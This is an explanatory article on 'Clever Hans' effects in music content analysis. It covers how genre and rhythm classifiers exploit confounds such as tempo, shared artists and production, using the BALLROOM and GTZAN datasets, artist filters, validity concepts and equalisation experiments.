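# Clever Hans effects in music content analysis: finding the cues that classifiers rely on

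## What a "horse" is, and why accuracy cannot expose one

A music content analysis system takes a recording and automatically describes some aspect of it, such as its genre, rhythm, mood or instruments. Music content analysis is part of music information retrieval, a field whose products include search engines, recommendation services and Shazam, the phone app that names the song playing in a room. Since 1995, researchers have published hundreds of systems for recognising genre alone. They have mostly judged these systems by taking recordings that people have already labelled, running the system on some of them, and counting how often its output matches the label.

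Some music classifiers score very well for reasons that have little to do with the task. If a dataset holds only fast recordings under one dance label and only slow ones under another, a program can label the two dances correctly by measuring only tempo. Researchers call such a program a "horse", after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early 1900s.

### Clever Hans

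Wilhelm von Osten spent four years teaching his horse, Hans, letters, numerals and simple sums. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. According to Bob Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, anyone could ask Hans to add, subtract, multiply or divide, and he could respond to questions written on a slate. Von Osten came to believe that he had taught the horse what numbers mean. The psychologist Carl Stumpf led a panel of 13 experts who examined the demonstrations and found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

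Another psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, found the explanation through controlled experiments, and his account appeared in English in 1911 as *Clever Hans*. Pfungst kept the same questions and still counted correct answers, but he changed how the questions were put. Hans failed when he wore a blindfold or when nobody present knew the answer. Questioners tended to bow slightly as they asked, which started Hans tapping, and to straighten up when he reached the right number, which made him stop. They did not know they were doing this, which is why a panel looking for fraud found none.

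Sturm brought the name into machine listening with *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"* (2014). That paper and his forum post *On horses in MIR* (2014) define a horse as a system appearing capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognising genre from sound, "but actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". The definition excludes programs that get most answers wrong, which are just poor programs, and those that get them right from the relevant characteristics, which are solutions. The name spread to machine learning at large after Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied it to learned predictors in general in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Elsewhere researchers often say "shortcut", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey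 of that literature, treats the two terms as equivalent.

### From recording to label

Following a recording through a system shows where an irrelevant cue can get in. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each a sample of the sound wave at one instant. Ten seconds of single-channel sound at 22,050 samples per second is a list of 220,500 numbers. A list that long is hard to classify directly, so most systems work in two steps. A feature extractor E turns the recording r into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and a classifier C turns the features into a label. The whole system is S(r) = C(E(r)).

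Many features start from the spectrum, which is the amount of energy a sound has at each frequency over a short stretch of time. Most of a bass drum's energy is at low frequencies, while much of a cymbal's is at high frequencies. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress the spectrum into a handful of numbers. The details of the steps vary between programs. The following version comes from a rhythm classifier that Sturm (2016) analyzed in *The "Horse" Inside*.

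1. Cut the recording into overlapping frames of a tenth of a second and compute the spectrum of each.
2. Add up the energy within 64 overlapping frequency bands, whose centres lie one semitone apart (the step between neighbouring piano keys) and run from 110 Hz to 4.43 kHz.
3. Take the logarithm of each of the 64 sums.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the 64 values as a sum of waves, from very broad to very fine, and keep the first 13 coefficients.

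The first MFCC reflects the average energy over all bands. The second contrasts the low bands with the high ones, and each later coefficient captures a finer ripple in the spectrum. In the thirteenth, one ripple spans about 11 semitones, and any finer detail is lost. Thirteen MFCCs can therefore show whether a sound is dull or bright, but little about which notes it contains. Every feature extractor discards information, which limits the cues a classifier can use but does not ensure that the remaining cues are the right ones.

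The classifier learns its rules from examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training features and gives a new recording the label of the closest stored example. A neural network passes the features through layers of adjustable weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. To measure a classifier and check that it has not merely memorised its examples, researchers train it on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, they divide the dataset into several parts, test on each part once after training on the others, and average the results.

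Only the labels guide the training, and nothing in the procedure refers to rhythm or genre. If some other characteristic varies with the labels, the classifier can use it just as well. Such a characteristic is called a confound, a term from the design of experiments. Sturm and Flexer (2023) explain it in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* with a medical example. If doctors compare two blood pressure drugs by giving one to young patients and the other to elderly ones, they cannot tell whether the drug or the patients' age produced any difference they find.

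### The use case

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on what the system is for. Periodic onsets (the beginnings of notes or drum strokes) are relevant to finding a tempo and instrumentation is not, but the reverse is true for listing the instruments in a recording. *Formalizing the Problem of Music Description* (Sturm, Bardeli and colleagues, 2014) proposed that researchers make every element of the problem explicit beforehand, so that they don't decide what is relevant after the fact. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm calls the result a use case and gives it four parts: the music, the recordings of it, the descriptions the system may return, and the criteria of success.

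In his worked example, Shazam, the music is the set of songs in the company's database, exactly as they appear in particular recordings. The recordings are all ten-second recordings of those songs. The permitted descriptions include artist names, song titles and album titles, and success might mean naming the right song in a noisy bar or selling more music. Shazam matches landmarks in the spectrum against a stored index. It does not use melody or style, but it is not a horse, because the landmarks are relevant to identifying the exact recording.

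The task is less clear for BALLROOM, a public dataset of 698 half-minute excerpts of ballroom dance music. Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer made it for learning "repetitive rhythmic patterns" that indicate the dance. Later users treated it as a test of genre recognition, and some asked only that a system sort the recordings into the given classes by any means. For that last task, every cue is relevant and no system can be a horse, but such a system would have little use because the 698 recordings are already labelled.

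### What a high accuracy rules out

Sturm and Flexer ran a typical experiment on BALLROOM to examine what can be concluded from its results. They used 488 recordings for training and 210 for testing, computed 13 features that describe how the onsets in each recording repeat over time, and trained seven standard classifiers. The accuracies ranged from 66.2% to 71.9%. Picking among the eight labels at random gave about 12%, and always choosing the most frequent label gave 16%.

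Luck cannot explain a gap that large. The authors give a probability below e⁻²⁰⁰ that random guessing would reach even 60% recall, averaged over the labels. So the classifiers have learned something that connects the features with the labels.

A system can beat chance without musical knowledge, just as Hans beat chance at arithmetic without being able to add. Tzanetakis and Cook, whose dataset GTZAN became the most used benchmark for genre recognition, reasoned in 2002 that because their systems beat chance, the features must carry information about genre and musical content. Many later authors made the same inference. Sturm objects that this inference allows only two explanations, luck or "musical intelligence".

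BALLROOM offers several other explanations, as Sturm found when he listened to the recordings:

- A system could recognise the rhythmic patterns, as the dataset's makers intended.
- It could recognise instruments. The bandoneon, a kind of concertina, occurs only in the Tango recordings, and the Samba recordings contain drums and whistles that no other label has. A program with no information about rhythm at all could get a long way on this.
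- It could follow tempo, which differs from label to label because dance competitions prescribe it. Sturm traced the high score of one published rhythm classifier to a cue of this sort.
- It could use statistics with no evident musical meaning. Sturm reduced a feature curve to its mean, its variance and the number of times it crossed its midpoint, gave only these to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and still got over 70% of the labels right. He could not tell what musical task, if any, that classifier performs.

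All four systems may return "Samba" for a Samba recording played at a samba's tempo on a samba's drums. Accuracy counts only how often the output matches the label, so it leaves out whatever distinguishes the four systems. Precision (how many of the recordings given a label should have it), recall (how many of the recordings that should have a label get it) and the table of confusions between labels have the same limitation, because researchers compute them from the same pairs of outputs and labels.

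Cross-validation does not help, because it reshuffles recordings from a single collection, and the confound is in every part. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help either, just as watching Hans solve another thousand sums would not have helped Stumpf's panel. Sturm and Flexer's *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (2023), the peer-reviewed version of their argument, concludes that changing the features, the measure or the statistical test is not enough. Researchers have to change the experiment, as Pfungst did, so that the result depends on the intended ability.

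Sturm's *The State of the Art Ten Years After a State of the Art* (2014) surveyed nearly 500 publications on genre recognition and found that 91% of those with an experiment compared outputs with labels in this way. About 100 of the publications used GTZAN, which has further faults, including repeated recordings and wrong labels. The systems in those papers are not necessarily horses, but the papers' main evidence could not have shown it if they were. Sturm's *Revisiting Priorities* (2016) calls an evaluation reliable if it leads to a repeatable and statistically sound conclusion, and relevant if it logically addresses the question under investigation. Accuracy on BALLROOM can be reliable and still have no bearing on whether a system recognises rhythm.

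### A better system with a worse score

A system that does the right thing can also have low accuracy. Sturm imagines a classifier that has really learned the rhythm of the waltz. All the waltzes in BALLROOM are in triple metre (three beats to the bar) and everything else has two or four, so the classifier can identify every waltz by its metre. For any other rhythm, it picks one of the remaining labels at random.

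Sturm merges the labels Waltz and Viennese Waltz, which leaves seven. His measure is normalised accuracy: compute the share of correct answers for each label separately, then average the shares, so that a label with many recordings does not dominate. For Waltz the share is 1. For each of the other six it is 1/6 on average. The normalised accuracy is therefore

(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7,

or about 28.5%. A system that guesses throughout gets 1/7, about 14.3%. (Without normalisation the waltz system would reach about 38% on Sturm's test data, because a quarter of those recordings are waltzes.)

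Published systems score far higher than that. In Sturm's list of results on BALLROOM, the best accuracy in each publication ranges from 66.9% to 96.1%. A developer choosing by accuracy would discard the waltz system and keep a horse, and a reviewer would probably agree. The waltz system's low score does reflect how little use it is to anyone who needs all seven dances. But it is the only one of the two that recognises rhythm at all, and ranking systems by accuracy would not reveal this.

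### Four kinds of validity

The gap between a score and its interpretation is an old problem in the experimental sciences, and psychologists in particular have terms for it. Sturm and Flexer take theirs from a 2002 textbook on causal inference by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. In their usage, validity means the truth of an inference from evidence. It therefore applies to the conclusions drawn from an experiment, not to the experiment itself, and the same experiment may support one conclusion but not another.

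Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things really vary together. We can validly conclude that the seven classifiers beat guessing on BALLROOM, but it is harder to establish that one type of classifier beats another. In the experiment above, the classifiers that model each label with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution got 71.4% and 71.9%, while four of the five nearest-neighbour classifiers got 70% or less. These results do not establish that Gaussian models suit this dataset better, because the apparent ranking depended on how the recordings were split. When Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, the best Gaussian model beat the best nearest-neighbour model only about three times in five.

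Once a relationship is established, internal validity concerns its cause. "The classifiers succeed because they recognise rhythm" is a causal claim, and it holds only if there is no other way to get BALLROOM's labels right. The most obvious alternative is tempo. To test it, the test recordings were stretched or squeezed in time without changing the pitch, which alters the tempo but preserves the rhythmic pattern. With changes of up to 15% in either direction, the accuracy of all seven classifiers fell to the level of guessing, although a listener would still recognise a waltz played a tenth faster as a waltz. The causal claim therefore fails, and the original scores support only the claim that the classifiers have learned something about BALLROOM.

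Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. An arm cuff measures blood pressure indirectly, but physics connects its reading with the pressure in the artery. No comparable theory connects the share of correct labels with an ability to recognise rhythm. Even the labels in BALLROOM are ambiguous, since they may refer to a rhythm, a dance, or the tempo that competition rules require. Waltz and Viennese Waltz differ partly in tempo, so a system that attended only to rhythm would have trouble telling them apart. The connection between accuracy and what it is meant to measure is weaker still when researchers use genre recognition accuracy as a proxy for musical similarity or user satisfaction.

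External validity concerns whether a causal conclusion carries over to other people, places or data. A drug that lowers blood pressure in Germany may not do so in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ. In music, the obvious check is to test a classifier on a second collection. Genre classifiers trained on one dataset tend to lose much of their accuracy on another, partly because annotators disagree about what labels such as "rock" mean. In one study that Sturm and Flexer cite, listeners who sorted songs into 19 genres got between 26% and 71% of them right.

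Some researchers would attribute the whole problem to the data. Thibault Langlois, answering Sturm's post in 2014, argued that a large and difficult enough dataset would make horses rare, and that training on one big collection and testing on a separate one would make them less likely. Separate testing does guard against a confound found only in the first collection, but both collections may contain the same confound. Sturm and Flexer tested their seven classifiers, trained on BALLROOM, on 3,484 recordings that other researchers had downloaded from the same website more than a decade later. Accuracy fell only a little, to between 62.2% and 68.2%, so what the classifiers had learned did carry over. But the website still sold music for dance competitions, so tempo may well have correlated with the label in the new recordings too. The result therefore leaves open whether the classifiers use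 rhythm, and a larger dataset alone would not have settled that question.

### Whether a horse can be useful

Sturm largely agrees with the engineer who may say that none of this matters as long as the labels come out right. He told his colleagues that calling a system a horse is "not meant to be an aspersion", and that its usefulness depends entirely on whether a system that relies on confounded characteristics can meet the requirements of the use case. Sometimes it can. For example, a shop that sells only music for dance competitions might want its new stock sorted by dance. Because the competition rules fix the tempo and the stock follows them, a program that goes by tempo may do the job cheaply and well.

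The same program is close to worthless to a student who wants to find waltz rhythms in folk recordings, or to a composer who wants help writing them. Its score on BALLROOM is the same in all three cases. The cases differ in whether the link between tempo and dance holds in the music at hand, and the buyer cannot check this without knowing that the program relies on tempo. This is a practical reason to look for the cue even in a system that already works. A developer who finds the cue also learns what to repair, as Sturm points out, and which test would have caught the fault.

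## GTZAN: artists and recordings shared between training and test data

The choice of recordings can introduce a confound into a dataset, and nobody can find it without knowing what the recordings are. GTZAN had this problem for ten years. George Tzanetakis released the dataset in 2002 as 1,000 half-minute excerpts, 100 for each of ten genre labels, without titles or artists. Of the hundred or so publications that had used it by 2012, only five outside Sturm's work gave any sign that someone had listened to it. One of the five, from 2006, reported the impression that no artist appears twice, which was badly wrong.

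### What the excerpts are

Sturm (2012), in *An Analysis of the GTZAN Music Genre Dataset*, published the first index of GTZAN's contents and an initial list of its faults. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, extended both. He first used an audio fingerprinter, a program that identifies recordings much as Shazam does, to search a database of more than 30 million songs. The program identified 606 of the excerpts, four of them wrongly. He identified another 313 by hand, which left 81 unknown.

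The identified excerpts come from 248 artists. The 81 unidentified excerpts could add at most one artist each, so the dataset has no more than 329 artists. The artists are spread unevenly across the labels. Disco has at least 55 artists, but all 100 blues excerpts come from nine, and 35 of the 100 reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley.

Sturm searched for repeats by comparing every pair of excerpts with a simplified version of Shazam's fingerprint and listening to the matches. He found 50 exact repetitions, in which two files contain the same part of the same recording. Another 21 repeats come from a different part of a recording already in the dataset, and 13 are other versions of the same song, such as covers and live takes. The jazz label has 13 pairs of identical excerpts, all by Coleman Hawkins. "Lady Marmalade" and "Bootylicious" each appear four times under pop. One excerpt of Queen's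 "Tie Your Mother Down" appears under both rock and metal, so a system that always gives the same answer to the same sound must get one of the two wrong.

Wrong labels are harder to establish than repeats, because someone first has to decide what the labels mean. In 2012 Sturm judged the labels by textbook descriptions of the genres, under which a country song should have a twang and perhaps a banjo. He gave this up when he saw how loosely the genre names fit the music. GTZAN's blues category includes a good deal of zydeco, an accordion-led dance music from Louisiana, and its disco category goes well beyond the dance music of the seventies. He switched to a three-step procedure based on the tags that last.fm users attach to songs and artists. Each tag comes with a count of how widely listeners use it.

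1. For each label, add up the counts of every tag over all identified excerpts. Keep the "top tags", the smallest set of most-used tags that makes up more than half of the total.
2. Score each excerpt x against each label g with C(x, g) = Σ pₓ(t) · q_g(t). The sum runs over the top tags t of the label, pₓ(t) is the share of tag t in the excerpt's own counts, and q_g(t) is its share in the label's counts.
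3. Compare the result with the score of a typical excerpt of that label. An excerpt counts as mislabelled if its score for its own label is less than a tenth of the typical one, or if its score for some other label comes close to the typical one or exceeds it.

"Leaning On The Everlasting Arm" by the South African choir Ladysmith Black Mambazo is labelled pop in GTZAN, but its main tags are "african", "world" and "southafrica". It scores zero for pop, compared with 0.0453 for a typical pop excerpt, and its only score above zero is 0.0001 for rock. Sturm therefore counts it as mislabelled, although this does not mean it should be labelled rock.

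The procedure yields 93 mislabelings, but the number depends on the rule. In the 2014 journal article, Sturm used a simpler count of matching tags and set aside cases where the tags were missing or absurd, such as a song by the rap group Public Enemy that users had tagged "glam rock" and "Symphonic Rock". That left 52 "potential" mislabelings. Listeners may reasonably disagree about many of the mislabelings, unlike the repeats, which anyone can confirm by listening to the two files.

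### How an artist becomes a cue

Seventeen of GTZAN's blues excerpts are by Robert Johnson, who recorded in the 1930s with his voice and a guitar. If a researcher splits the dataset into random halves, the chance that all 17 land in the same half is less than one in 65,000. The classifier will therefore almost certainly train on some Johnson recordings labelled blues and be tested on others. It can label these correctly by matching his voice, his guitar or the sound of old records, without learning what his music has in common with that of other blues musicians, such as Muddy Waters, who is not in the dataset.

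Classifiers can also use production as a cue. *Artist filtering for non-western music classification* describes an "album effect", in which classifiers often do better when the training and test data contain songs from the same album. The supposed cause is the album's production, including its recording quality, mixing, equalisation (the balance between frequency ranges) and effects. Producers can carry the same habits from one artist to the next, so some researchers speak of a "producer effect". MFCCs are well suited to picking up these traits because they describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which equalisation changes.

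Researchers knew about album and artist effects well before anyone had catalogued GTZAN. Sturm cites two papers from 2005, one by Mandel and Ellis on albums and one by Pampalk and colleagues on artists, and argues that both effects are confounds. The usual remedy is an artist filter, which puts all of an artist's recordings on the same side of the split. Flexer (2007), in *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification*, found that sharing artists between training and test data makes accuracy too optimistic and "selectively favours" particular classification approaches. The second finding is more serious for a benchmark, because researchers could still use the scores to choose between systems if every score rose by the same amount.

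### Five systems and four ways of splitting the data

No one had measured how much artist repetition matters in GTZAN, so Sturm tested five systems. Three of them share a set of simple features: 13 MFCCs and three other short-term measures of the sound, averaged over stretches of about three seconds. They differ only in the classifier. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the other two work with averages:

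- The minimum-distance classifier compares the recording with the average of each label.
- The minimum Mahalanobis distance classifier does the same, but it also takes into account how much the features vary and how they vary together.

The other two systems had some of the highest accuracies reported on GTZAN. SRCAM computes 768 features modelled on human hearing. It approximates the features of a test excerpt by combining those of a few training examples, and chooses the label whose examples give the closest approximation. MAPsCAT uses scattering features, discussed in a later section, and models their values for each label with a bell-shaped distribution.

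Sturm trained and tested all five with two-fold cross-validation, and he divided the data into halves in four ways:

- at random;
- at random, after removing 68 repeats and two badly distorted excerpts;
- with an artist filter;
- with an artist filter, after removing the same 70 excerpts.

He repeated each random split ten times, but he built the artist-filtered split by hand, so there is only one version. Each half contains 500 excerpts, and he tried to keep the same kinds of music in both. For example, both blues halves contain Delta blues and zydeco. One reggae half has Bob Marley, Peter Tosh and Prince Buster, and the other has Burning Spear, Jimmy Cliff and Desmond Dekker.

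Removing the repeats made little difference to four of the systems. Only the nearest-neighbour classifier got clearly worse, with its normalised accuracy falling from 63% to about 60%. This is expected, because an exact copy in the training data lies at distance zero from the test excerpt and so is always the nearest neighbour. One extra copy has little effect on a classifier that works with averages. SRCAM also relies on individual training examples, so it has some of the same weakness. Its accuracy fell little overall, but its recall tended to fall most for the labels with the most repeats.

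The artist filter had a much larger effect. All five systems lost accuracy, from 7 points for the minimum-distance classifier to 25 points for MAPsCAT. SRCAM lost 22 points, more than a quarter of its score. In earlier work, Sturm had measured both SRCAM and MAPsCAT at 83%, and with the artist filter both fell below 56%. (Some of that difference has another cause. The 83% came from ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves nine tenths of the data for training instead of half. The losses of 22 and 25 points compare like with like.)

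SRCAM's results for individual labels also suggest that shared artists affected its scores. Sturm reports that its F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 62 points for blues, which has nine artists, and by 29 points for reggae, which has many Bob Marley excerpts.

Part of the loss may have another cause, because an artist filter not only prevents a system from recognising artists but also makes the training music less like the test music. A system that learns reggae without hearing any Bob Marley may do worse on his songs even if it uses only rhythm and instrumentation. With only four or five blues artists in each half, the choice of artists also matters a lot, and one split isn't enough to tell how much the results would vary with a different choice. The 22 points are therefore an estimate of how far the usual score overstates performance on new artists, and matching voices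 or studios may account for only part of them. The overstatement is a problem for anyone classifying new artists, whatever its cause.

The artist filter also changed the ranking. To compare two systems, Sturm took the excerpts on which exactly one of them was right. Two equally good systems should each be right on about half of these, and a binomial test gives the probability of a more lopsided result. With random splits, SRCAM came first and MAPsCAT second, both significantly better than the three simple systems. With the artist filter, SRCAM stayed first, but MAPsCAT no longer differed significantly from the minimum-distance classifier or its Mahalanobis variant. The nearest-neighbour classifier dropped to last place. A researcher who used only the random splits would have concluded that scattering features are better for genre recognition than a handful of MFCCs, and other authors had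 drawn similar conclusions.

SRCAM still did best on classical, but Sturm's list of its mistakes with that label is odd. SRCAM labelled Led Zeppelin's "The Song Remains The Same" and the Ethiopians' "Reggae Hit the Town" as classical, and it labelled the first movement of Tchaikovsky's sixth symphony as rock. Sturm concludes that these errors argue against any ability to recognise classical music. That is a little strong, since a system can have a real but crude ability to recognise a genre and still make ridiculous mistakes. But nobody who heard the excerpts would make these mistakes, and they could not be seen from the label's high score.

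### Why 100% would be a bad sign

If some of the labels are wrong, a system that recognises genre perfectly will lose points. Sturm estimated how many by taking 59 of the excerpts he considered mislabelled and assuming that a "perfect" system would give each the label that best fits its tags. For instance, it would label a zydeco song filed under country as blues, which would count as an error. Where two labels fit about equally well, he split the point between them. He also assumed that the 81 unidentified excerpts have the right labels.

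The share of "correct" answers for such a system is 100% for blues and classical, 99% for country and reggae, 98% for jazz, 96.5% for hip hop, 95.6% for pop, 92% for disco, 90% for metal and 75% for rock. The average is about 94.5%, compared with 94.8% in the 2014 article, which used 52 mislabelings and the simpler rule.

A system that scores above this must reproduce some labels that Sturm considers wrong. This is easy when the training and test data share artists. Eight of the rock excerpts he counts as mislabelled are by the group Simply Red. A system that uses something like genre might label them pop, which would be marked wrong. One that has learned to recognise Simply Red from the training half will label them rock and score higher, despite being worse at recognising genre.

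The exact figure is less reliable than the argument. It depends on last.fm tags and on a threshold that Sturm chose partly because it reproduced many of his earlier judgements. He also changed his interpretation of the figure, from the best accuracy a perfect system could reach (94.5%, in 2013) to the worst result to expect from one (94.8%, in 2014). The later interpretation is safer, since many of these excerpts are borderline and a perfect system might happen to match the dataset's labels on some of them. A score of 96% is therefore a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't prove a fault by itself.

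Six published results lay close to the limit, and when investigated, all six turned out to be wrong or open to challenge. Sturm traced four of them to mistakes in the experimental procedure. A fifth contradicted many other results, and the sixth was unlikely to have come from the system described in its paper. Sturm also wrote that researchers cannot simply rescale their results, say that "94.8 in GTZAN is the new 100", and carry on as before, because a score below the limit may also rest on confounds.

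### Three replies from reviewers

Among other objections, reviewers of Sturm's manuscripts argued that GTZAN's faults affect all systems in the same ways, and that published scores on it therefore remain comparable, since everyone has worked with the same flawed data. At least one published paper made both claims too.

Both claims are about all systems, so one counterexample is enough to refute each. The first is false because removing the repeats lowered the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier but not that of the Mahalanobis classifier. The second is false because MAPsCAT beat the simple systems under one split but could not be distinguished from two of them under the other. Results from five systems cannot show which of the roughly 100 published results are inflated, or by how much. Almost all of those published results came from splits without an artist filter, so they may rank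 the systems in the wrong order. Finding out would require running the systems again.

Other reviewers thought the exercise was out of date. One wrote that researchers already agreed that GTZAN should be discarded, and another wrote that recent publications no longer used it. Sturm found that more papers had used GTZAN in the three years from 2010 to 2012 than in its first eight years, and that none of them mentioned any such agreement.

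He also argued against discarding GTZAN. A newer or larger dataset may contain the same faults that nobody has looked for, while GTZAN now has an index and a list of its faults. These faults resemble those of real collections, so researchers can use them, for example, to test how a system responds to repeats and bad labels. He partly accepted the complaint that 1,000 excerpts are too few to represent ten genres.

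His case for keeping GTZAN is convincing for experiments that examine how a system behaves. It is less convincing for the most common use of GTZAN, which is to show that a new system is better than older ones. The blues category has only nine artists, so a split that keeps them apart trains a system on some of them and tests it on the other four or five. This is a better test than one that shares artists between training and test data, but it is still very small.

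### GTZAN since 2013

Researchers kept using GTZAN, and most did not use it carefully. *A Critical Survey of Research in Music Genre Recognition* (Green, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) covers 560 publications, nearly all from 2013 to 2022. Of the 545 with an experiment, 254 (47%) used GTZAN, compared with 23% in Sturm's survey of earlier years. The next most popular dataset, from a 2004 contest, appeared in 50.

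In their survey, Green and colleagues also checked whether researchers had heeded the warnings about GTZAN's faults. Of 250 papers published after 2012 that reported a system's accuracy against GTZAN's labels, 188 did not mention the faults. The other 62 did, but 46 of those then ignored or dismissed the faults. Several appealed to GTZAN's popularity as a benchmark. One group wrote that "these small problems can not seriously damage our results", which is hard to believe without a test, given the losses of 7 to 25 points.

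Some of this may be because researchers don't know about the faults. As late as March 2022, the page from which Tzanetakis's group distributed GTZAN did not mention any, and Green and colleagues found only two online repositories that did. A student who downloads the files from elsewhere has no reason to suspect that 13 of the jazz excerpts are copies. A better split, usually called "fault-filtered", has been available for years. Kereliuk and colleagues made it, and it was the first public split to take account of what the dataset contains, but the survey found only 15 publications that used it. A few other groups made their own splits.

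More recently, GTZAN has also been used to benchmark pretrained models. These models learn from large music collections, mostly without labels for the task in question, and turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use as features. *MARBLE* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compares such models on 18 tasks across 12 datasets, and uses GTZAN for beat tracking and for one of its two genre tasks. For the genre task, they used 930 excerpts in what they call the "fail-filtered" split. This is presumably the fault-filtered version, since removing Sturm's 68 repeats and two distorted excerpts from the original 1,000 leaves 930.

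In MARBLE's standard setting, the pretrained model stays fixed and a small neural network learns to map its embeddings to the labels. Yuan and colleagues tested nine versions of seven models this way. Accuracy on the genre task ranged from 65.2% for CLMR, a small model trained to recognise altered copies of the same recording, to 77.9% for Jukebox, a music generator with five billion parameters. The best earlier result they list is 83.5%, from a system not bound by MARBLE's restrictions.

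Comparing these figures with the accuracies above 90% from around 2009 is meaningless, because the older systems benefited from repeats and shared artists, and some of their results were mistaken. The lower figures therefore don't show that genre recognition got worse. A comparison with the 56% of SRCAM and MAPsCAT is more reasonable and suggests real progress, although the splits and the amount of training data differ. Yuan and colleagues note that GTZAN contains less than ten hours of music, which makes the evaluation "more subject to bias", and they plan to add larger datasets.

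Pretraining can also expose a model to artists in the test data. An artist filter keeps Bob Marley out of either the training half or the test half of GTZAN, but it doesn't control which recordings were used for pretraining. Jukebox was trained on 1.2 million songs from a private collection, which very likely includes some by Marley, Queen or Madonna. MusiCNN, another of the seven models, was trained to predict tags for the songs in a large public dataset, and such tags often name the genre. Its training data may therefore have included some of GTZAN's artists, with tags close to the correct genre labels. A proper artist filter for these models would also have to cover the pretraining data, and only the owner of a private collection can apply one to it.

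## Genre classifiers that fail when the sound is equalised

An artist filter changes which recordings a system learns from but leaves their sound unchanged. In other experiments, Sturm trained genre classifiers as usual and then equalised the music he tested them on, altering the balance between low and high frequencies much as a listener does with an amplifier's bass and treble controls. Equalisation leaves the notes, words, rhythm and tempo as they were, and people can tell country from metal on an AM radio as well as on FM. A system that recognises genre should therefore cope with moderate equalisation, but two of the most accurate genre classifiers of their time could not.

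### The two systems

In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) rebuilt both systems and examined them in three experiments. One of the systems, AdaBFFs, had the highest accuracy in the 2005 genre contest of MIREX, a recurring evaluation campaign for music analysis programs. AdaBFFs cuts a recording into windows of 46 milliseconds and computes 60 numbers for each. Forty are MFCCs, and most of the others also describe the spectrum. It then keeps only the mean and variance of each number over three seconds, which gives 120 features.

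Means and variances do not depend on the order of the windows, so shuffling the windows within each three-second stretch would remove the rhythm and melody but leave the features the same. Researchers call this kind of summary a "bag of frames".

The classifier in AdaBFFs consists of 2,500 rules, each of which compares one feature with a threshold and casts a weighted vote for or against each of the ten labels. The training algorithm, AdaBoost, adds the rules one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that the earlier rules got wrong.

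The other system was SRCAM, which was also used in the artist-filter experiment and classifies a recording by approximating it as a combination of a few training examples. Its 768 features measure how strongly the energy in each frequency band fluctuates at eight rates, from 2 to 256 times a second. The slower rates can carry some information about rhythm. Sturm developed SRCAM from a system by Panagakis, Kotropoulos and Arce, who had reported 91% on GTZAN. In a preprint of his study, Sturm cites the three researchers as saying that a bug in their experiment explains the difference between their figure and his.

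Sturm ran cross-validation on GTZAN ten times for each system. AdaBFFs averaged 77.6% and SRCAM 82.0%. The designers of AdaBFFs had published 83%, and Sturm thought they might have used larger decision trees than his one-threshold rules. He used GTZAN despite knowing its faults because he wanted to find out why these systems did so well on it. He did not separate the training and test sets by artist, so both averages include any gain from testing on artists who were also in the training set.

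### The same mistakes in every round

Sturm examined the labels given to individual excerpts, whereas researchers normally report only an average over the cross-validation. Each system labelled every excerpt once in each of the ten repetitions, each time after training on a different selection of the other recordings. Sturm picked out the excerpts that received the same wrong label all ten times, but discussed only those connected with disco because space was limited.

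AdaBFFs mislabelled ten of the 100 disco excerpts in this way: four as pop, three as rock, and one each as classical, country and hip hop. SRCAM mislabelled twelve: three each as hip hop, pop and reggae, two as classical and one as rock. Three excerpts received the same wrong label from both systems, and Sturm finds all three mistakes forgivable. Both systems labelled one of these excerpts classical. It comes from a well-known disco track, but in this part Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer sing slowly over piano and strings, without drums or a bass line.

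Other mistakes are harder to excuse. AdaBFFs labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock and "Boogie Nights" as pop in every round. SRCAM labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" as hip hop, "Funkytown" as reggae, and a fast synthesiser track by Bronski Beat as classical. Both systems mislabelled an excerpt with funk guitar, cowbells and handclaps every time, AdaBFFs as rock and SRCAM as reggae. AdaBFFs also labelled 13 excerpts from other categories as disco every time. Eight of them were rock, including the Beach Boys' "Good Vibrations". SRCAM did the same with five excerpts, two of which were also among AdaBFFs' 13: a Rolling Stones song from 1969 and a hip hop track by Afrika Bambaataa.

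Repeated mistakes on the same excerpt are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training sets overlapped heavily between rounds. For any given excerpt, AdaBFFs trained on about 80% of the other recordings in each round and SRCAM on about 90%, so a system that got an excerpt wrong once was likely to get it wrong again. The ten rounds do rule out an unlucky split as the cause of the mistake.

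Sturm anticipated the objection that it is unfair to judge a system by its errors when it labels most disco excerpts correctly. He replied that he was asking how a system recognises disco, while accuracy measures only how often it does. The errors make it hard to believe that either system had learned the features he lists for the style, such as a steady tempo of around 120 beats per minute, open hi-hats on the off-beats and a bouncy electric bass. But they don't show what the systems had learned instead. A system that used these features but measured them poorly could also make strange mistakes.

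### One song under ten labels

In the second experiment, Sturm trained both systems on all of GTZAN, then gave them half a minute of "Big Balls in Cowtown" by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, a song in the country style Western Swing. Both systems labelled it country.

He passed the excerpt through a bank of 95 filters, each of which lets through a narrow range of frequencies. One covers everything below 110 Hz, and the centres of the other 94 run from 110 Hz to about 9 kHz. He could produce many versions of the same performance by switching off some of these 94 and adding up the rest. AdaBFFs gave each of the ten GTZAN labels to at least one version. SRCAM gave eight of the labels, all except metal and rock.

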